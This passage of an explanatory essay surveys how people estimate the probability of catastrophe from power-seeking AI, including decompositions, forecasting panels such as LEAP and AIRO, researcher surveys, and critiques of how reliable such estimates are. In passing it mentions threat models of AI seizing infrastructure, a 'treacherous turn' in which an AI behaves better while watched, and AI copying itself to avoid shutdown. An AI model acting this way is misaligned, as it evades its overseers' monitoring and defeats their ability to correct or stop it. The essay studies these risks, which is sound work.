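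He also gave a good reason not to prefer short arguments automatically. Merging several steps into one can hide how many conditions must hold for the combined step to be true, and some events do depend on many conditions. But a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI if the individual probabilities are right.

### Steps that depend on each other

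Carlsmith asks for the probability of each step given the earlier ones, as do Cappelen and colleagues, but these probabilities are hard to judge in practice. People tend to judge each step on its own, which can change the final probability a lot.

Suppose you think the strong optimist and the pessimist in the table of survival stories are equally likely to be right. Your estimate of the risk should then be about 33%, halfway between the optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 65.6%. Averaging their estimates for each story first gives the wrong answer. Each of the four stories would have a 50% chance of failing, halfway between 10% and 90%, and multiplying those four chances gives only 6.25%.

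The calculation goes wrong because it ignores that each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. If there turns out to be no technical plateau, the probability that he is right rises to 90%. The ban then has an 82% chance of failing, not 50%, and if it fails too, alignment becomes even more likely to fail.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. They argue that each story faces a different challenge. But these challenges can share a cause. Intense competition between developers, for example, would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for work on alignment and oversight.

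Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. Carlsmith expects that serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, could frighten governments into imposing much stricter rules. In that case, a step towards catastrophe would make the next step less likely.

### Does uncertainty about the inputs lower the risk?

Most people who decompose the risk give one number for each step, even when they are very unsure of it. Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this makes the danger look larger than it is. He asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk to estimate a set of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The estimates assumed that somebody invents AGI and covered only catastrophes in which it escapes human control. When he averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the averages, he got a risk of 18.7%.

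He then used a computer to build 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each question in a forecast, it picked one person's answer at random, then it multiplied the answers together. About half of the forecasts put the risk below 3%, while about 5% put it at 50% or more. Bates explained that the results were lopsided because high answers at other steps can't cancel out a very low one. His headline estimate was 1.6%.

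That figure depends on an unusual kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it for two forecasts, you convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the square root and convert back. Very low forecasts reduce it much more than they reduce an ordinary average. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

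This average can be reasonable for combining the opinions of several experts, but it is wrong if the forecasts represent worlds we might be living in, which is how Bates described them. If you have an even chance of being in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 50% risk, your risk is 25.5%. One reader noticed that 7.6% of the artificial forecasts had a risk above 35%. Those alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, which is more than the supposed total of 1.6%.

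The ordinary average of the artificial forecasts is 9.65%. Multiplying the ordinary averages for each step, without the simulation, gives 9.74%. The two results should be nearly equal when the steps are independent, so uncertainty about the inputs hasn't lowered the average risk. The drop to 1.6% comes from using a different kind of average.

Other readers objected that the steps aren't independent. Imagine that one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99% to each. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you mix their answers at random, as Bates did, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the artificial forecasters are optimists about some steps and pessimists about others. Real people are often optimistic or pessimistic throughout. After this criticism, he also worked out the results with each person's answers kept together:

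| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | about 17% | 2.3% |

Bates called dependence the strongest objection to his method. He also said he cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread of possible risks, and he has a point. In his example, a house has a 10% yearly risk of fire, but you then learn that the risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for others. It makes sense to find out who wired yours before you buy expensive insurance.

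Research on AI could be valuable for the same reason, if we can learn from it whether the risk is high or low. The artificial forecasts reflect how much 42 people disagreed, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction, so the forecasts don't show that the risk is probably low.

### Inputs that people can measure

Engineers who use fault trees for nuclear plants can count how often pumps and valves fail. Analysts can take similar measurements for some narrower harms from AI, such as AI-assisted hacking. They can test how often an AI breaks into a copy of a company's network, count reported attacks and look up the cost of past ones. If criminals attempt 2,000 attacks a year, 3% succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected loss is $120 million a year. Analysts still have to guess some inputs, such as how many more criminals would try if they had a better AI, but they can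 check whether the model was roughly right by comparing its estimate with next year's losses.

Nobody can do the same for superintelligence yet, because there are no failure rates for systems that don't exist, and tests on today's AI may be poor evidence about a far more capable one. An AI planning a treacherous turn would also behave better when it was being watched, which a valve doesn't do. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

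Some of his premises may become easier to judge. If AI systems start causing serious damage by seeking power, researchers could study how often this happens and how well people respond. That would help them judge the premise about a trillion dollars of damage, but it would help much less with the premise that such damage leads to permanent disempowerment, which could happen only once.

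## What do surveys and forecasting panels find?

Ord, Fodor and Carlsmith each estimated the risk more or less alone. Researchers have also asked panels of dozens, hundreds or thousands of people about it. Most of these studies include AI experts, and several also include superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accuracy on questions about the near future.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

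The largest current panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, plans to run for three years. The same participants answer questions about AI in repeated rounds, called waves. They include experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Among the experts are computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy researchers.

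Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was mostly about risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, both for catastrophes from any cause and for those that AI directly causes.

They also answered under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers for catastrophes caused by AI. The middle row, which assumes neither scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

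| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the risk is roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario.

The bottom row is most relevant to anyone who shares the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts, but the experts were probably imagining a world that few of them expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence.

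In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Like Carlsmith, some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first.

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was about 67% in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Some of those who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that it's hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. So part of the disagreement is about what "caused by AI" means. If terrorists release a virus they designed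 with an AI's help, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to terrorism.

Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. The superforecasters' estimate was the highest of the three, despite their reputation for dismissing the dangers of AI. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

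### Why these are not extinction probabilities

An AI-caused war that killed a billion people, more than 10% of the world's population, would count as a catastrophe in Wave 9 even though seven billion people would survive. The median expert's 10% probability of catastrophe under rapid progress is therefore an upper limit on their probability of sudden extinction, which could be far lower.

The risk of existential catastrophe could be higher than the Wave 9 estimate, because some existential catastrophes kill hardly anyone. The estimate doesn't cover an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, a permanent dictatorship, or a decline in which people die off slowly over a century.

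MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". It surveyed 272 experts about the severity of different AI risks, and its scale counted any outcome that killed more than a million people as catastrophic, which is less than a hundredth of the toll in Wave 9.

In a September 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute itself confused two outcomes. It contrasted the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it described as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which may include futures in which nobody dies, so the two figures don't show how much more worried he is than the median expert.

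### Forecasts made by AI systems

The same post launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website on which AI systems make the forecasts. The institute picks the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AIRO* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

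AIRO uses the same threshold as Wave 9, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September 2026 with those of the LEAP experts, who answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| Period | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

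For the near future, the models were much less alarmed. They gave an AI catastrophe 0.47% by 2030 and only 0.01% within twelve months.

The models' estimates also differed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Harford, writing soon after the launch, reported a figure below 5% for 2050, not 6%. The difference may come from a later weekly run.

AIRO also tests how the forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risk assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of that prediction, meaning that AI improves faster than predicted. Under this assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

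These forecasts deserve some weight because AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But the four models' forecasts aren't independent. At the launch, two of the models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four could look up existing human forecasts. If a model reads the LEAP report and then gives a similar probability, its forecast may add little information.

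The models' main advantage is that they can answer hundreds of questions every week, including questions about disasters far below the headline threshold. Harford points out that people can observe these smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

### The survey of AI researchers

The 5% figure that newspapers often attribute to "AI researchers" comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted. One question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

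The mean is so far above the median because a minority of people gave very high answers. If only five people had replied, with answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 51%, the median, or middle answer, would be 5% and the mean would be 14.4% (72 divided by 5). If the highest answer had been 99% instead, the mean would have risen to 24% and the median would still be 5%.

The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to a reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that the ordinary average suited Bates's artificial forecasts. Reporting only the 5% median hides that many researchers think the danger is several times greater. The Forecasting Research Institute also mostly publishes medians, so its figures could hide many higher estimates too.

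The answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts gave another group of respondents a version with no deadline, in which the catastrophe had to come from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. A third version, also without a deadline, covered extinction or disempowerment from AI advances for any reason, and its median was 5%. Losing control is only one of those reasons, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, which may explain some of the difference, but naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

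Survey results also depend on who responds. Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a different survey, in which three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI. Epoch AI describes these respondents as "junior AI professionals" with views that are fairly common in the AI safety community, though it acknowledges that this is an oversimplification.

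The AI Impacts figures are now three years old. When a forum user asked for newer results in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied that the results of a 2024 edition "should be out soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, and a researcher who put the risk of extinction at 1% could hold it if she thought 1% was far too high.

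### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most surveys collect quick answers with no follow-up. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring people's forecasts closer together. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams.

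Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
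| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The experts' figures in the two AI rows come from the AI specialists. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

The AI specialists thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. If the AI specialists' ratio also held for the newer LEAP results, the LEAP experts' 10% for a catastrophe after rapid progress would mean roughly 2.5% for extinction. The ratio may well be higher for an AI that surpasses the best humans, since such an AI would be better able to kill the survivors of a catastrophe.

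Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds during the forecasting tournament, even among the most active.

The format may be part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details of the question by then. That participant's team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

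Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This may be because some people see the world as more dangerous in general. But it could also reflect good reasoning, since someone who expects very capable AI might also expect it to help terrorists design a virus.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some may have joined because they were already worried. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks than the rest, but that skill may have little to do with AI. The superforecasters had the better general forecasting record, although Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated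 it*, found that they have recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have.

The organisers also ran a separate survey of the public. People asked to give the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. Someone thinking in percentages may feel that 1% is already close to zero. An institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had thought about the risks before.

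### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute followed up the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who thought the risk from AI was very low (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who thought it was high. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the worried experts.

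This time the organisers included the kind of calls the tournament participant had wanted. Over eight weeks, people read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. Many AI takeovers wouldn't qualify, because billions of people might survive or the AI systems might run a huge economy of their own.

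At the start, the median sceptic gave 0.10% and the median worried participant 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so lack of understanding wasn't the problem. The organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so these figures don't show what superforecasters or AI experts think in general. The medians in the 2022 tournament were much closer together.

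The Forecasting Research Institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It had asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while the other group would be reassured if there were none.

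Yet learning the answer to even this question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The two sides mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030, so seeing it happen would do little to resolve their disagreement.

They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The project defined this as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work, and the median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, slightly more than the other side's 88%. Their disagreement was about what would happen next:

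- how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities in every relevant area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Several of these are the premises of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust that kind of argument. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future and wanted evidence of real AI systems behaving dangerously. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

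The gap was much smaller when the participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being, and the worried group gave 40%.

This agreement can't be attributed to the longer period alone, because this forecast also counts a future in which humanity is numerous but miserable, which the one for 2100 didn't. But timing clearly matters a great deal. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. A sceptic who gives a probability of 0.12% by 2100 may therefore think that AI is quite likely to go badly, only much later. Many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high.

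### The figures side by side

Two of the studies report a median of 5%, but for different events. The LEAP experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. The LEAP figure is more comparable to the 12% from the tournament's AI specialists, because the outcome and deadline are nearly the same. But the institute recruited the two groups differently, so the difference between 12% and 5% doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

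| Group | Date | Outcome | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 5% (2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid) |
| Four AI models (AIRO) | September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
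| AI specialists in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 worried experts | April–May 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | 20% |
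| 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 worried experts | April–May 2023 | Extinction, major population decline or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 40% |
| 11 sceptics | April–May 2023 | Extinction, major population decline or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 30% |

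## Can these probabilities be trusted?

The participants in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of debate. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from a figure too close to zero to read off the published graph up to 1%.

In 2024 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited this spread in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using such forecasts, but not to researchers making them or companies relying on them. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's number alone doesn't provide one. We would ask for the evidence if somebody announced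 an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

A forecaster can support a probability with past frequencies, with a theory, or with her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for estimating the probability of extinction from AI.

### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known to statisticians as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. For car insurance, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class for political events is harder. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

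People have suggested estimating the risk from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it, and those are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

Even plenty of data wouldn't necessarily make an extinction estimate reliable. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* discusses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Larger attacks are rarer, and the death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously, because the extension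 goes far beyond any attack on record. If the true curve bends down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many serious risks have no clear reference class. She cites James Acton, an expert on nuclear policy, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a present-day American election from results before 1804. Acton still thinks such forecasts are worth attempting, because forecasters have to ask what would raise the risk, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. This is a better reason to make forecasts than to trust the resulting probabilities, since people can learn that an attack on Crimea would make nuclear war more likely without knowing how likely it was before.

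### Theory

Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has ever seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use these to work out how often larger ones should happen. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and they don't address loss of control.

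Decompositions like Carlsmith's don't fill the gap, since every input is a judgement. They can also go wrong even when every input looks reasonable. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by splitting the contest into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was much too low. titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the rest.

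Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no adequate theory for estimating this risk, but almost every danger that humans create lacks one too. A government that required such a theory before acting could prepare for asteroids but would have to ignore engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

A theory may also be wrong. Bostrom has written that the chance of error in a risk assessment "is itself something we must factor into" the final probability. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reasonable but point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is mistaken. A figure adjusted in this way is therefore at least partly a guess.

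### Judgement

The tournament's participants wrote down their reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw little in them that an ordinary person wouldn't have thought of. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Superforecasters are trained to combine evidence and avoid bias, but that training can't help much if there is hardly any evidence to combine.

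People often trust forecasters who have been right before, even those who can't explain their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on elections is any evidence of skill at forecasting extinction from AI, because the two problems are so different. They add that extinction forecasts take too long to check, and that a track record may not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

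To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their logarithmic scores, a standard measure that penalises forecasters very heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster like G.

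This is too pessimistic. In their example F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score, or between one and two thousand if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters should expect about three of them to happen. If she is right, the chance that none does is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a poor score on those disasters would only show that she exaggerates rare risks in general, and she might still be right about AI.

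Forecasters who underestimate a danger can also score better than those who estimate it correctly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) considers a world with a 2% chance each year of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. On average, it takes 50 years for one to happen. Until then, forecasters who say 2% score worse than those who say roughly zero. After 20 years, there is still about a two in three chance that those who said roughly zero are ahead. A catastrophe that people survive eventually corrects the scores, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after human extinction.

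### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these probabilities are inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high P(doom) has also become a sign of commitment. And because the logarithmic score penalises underestimates so heavily, a forecaster who is undecided between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to report the higher figure.

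titotal describes another source of exaggeration. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes. A friend asks him for the chance that Yellowstone has an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. The same thing can happen when people say that nobody could be confident enough to put the risk from AI below 1%. Ignorance about a subject isn't evidence that something dramatic will happen.

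The lack of a reliable estimate isn't evidence of safety either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Several readers of their essay objected that uncertainty undermines this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it, or that the risk is small enough to neglect. One reader asked what we should do if we learned from a reliable source that aliens would arrive in twenty years, and knew nothing else about them. We would have no reference class or theory for estimating the danger, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

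Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the risk turned out to be high or low. They looked only for reasons why estimates might be too high. They explain that people use high estimates to justify restrictions, and that whoever wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof. This is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

### The case for giving a number anyway

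Hickman argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that numbers make those claims easier to examine. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The worried person already gives such an attack an 80% chance, so seeing one would raise her estimate only to 10.2%. The sceptic gives it a 1% chance, and Hickman imagines that seeing one would raise his estimate to one in a thousand.

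The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk of extinction after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times his total. He has to raise his estimate now or admit that the attack should alarm him less than he supposed. Hickman doesn't seem to have noticed this, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if he had only said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that a cyberattack would make him "more concerned".

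Still, consistency isn't accuracy. Somebody who says 10% and somebody who says one in a million can both be perfectly consistent.

Hickman's other example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. During those weeks some news articles predicted that Russia wouldn't invade. It invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but they had new evidence almost every day and a question that was answered within months, and forecasters of AI extinction have neither.

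### How AI forecasts have turned out

Hickman suggests tracking who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run, and trusting those people less about the long run. The 2022 tournament included short-term questions partly for this purpose. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the average probabilities participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

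| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But both overestimated climate technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

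Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which is an example of Sempere's problem. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending existing trends.

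The experts were less wrong about AI and also more worried about it, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This is weak evidence, because there were only 38 questions and each person's score combines AI with other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

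In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who assumed that whatever these executives expected within six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

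Todd also scored his own August 2025 forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one in 2026. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in other fields seem to fail there.

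*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has happened on most of its measures, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### Why the pace of progress doesn't settle the danger

These errors concern how quickly AI improves. The chance of catastrophe also depends on what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores contain almost no information about either.

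The eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, but gave an existential catastrophe from AI only a 0.12% chance. If they became certain that powerful AI would arrive and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise to about 0.13%.

Timing should matter more to them than that. They thought it would probably take centuries for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. If it happens in the 2030s, there will be several more decades before 2100 for things to go wrong, and people will have had less time to prepare. The experts on the LEAP panel allowed for this. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5% in general and 10% if progress is rapid. By their estimates, someone who had badly underestimated the pace of AI might need to double her estimate, but not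 multiply it by a hundred.

For the same reason, having foreseen rapid progress doesn't make someone's estimate of extinction risk much more credible. The heads of AI companies have been close to right about capabilities, which makes Dario Amodei's views on what AI will be able to do next year more credible, but not his 25% estimate for things going very badly.

### Rating the methods

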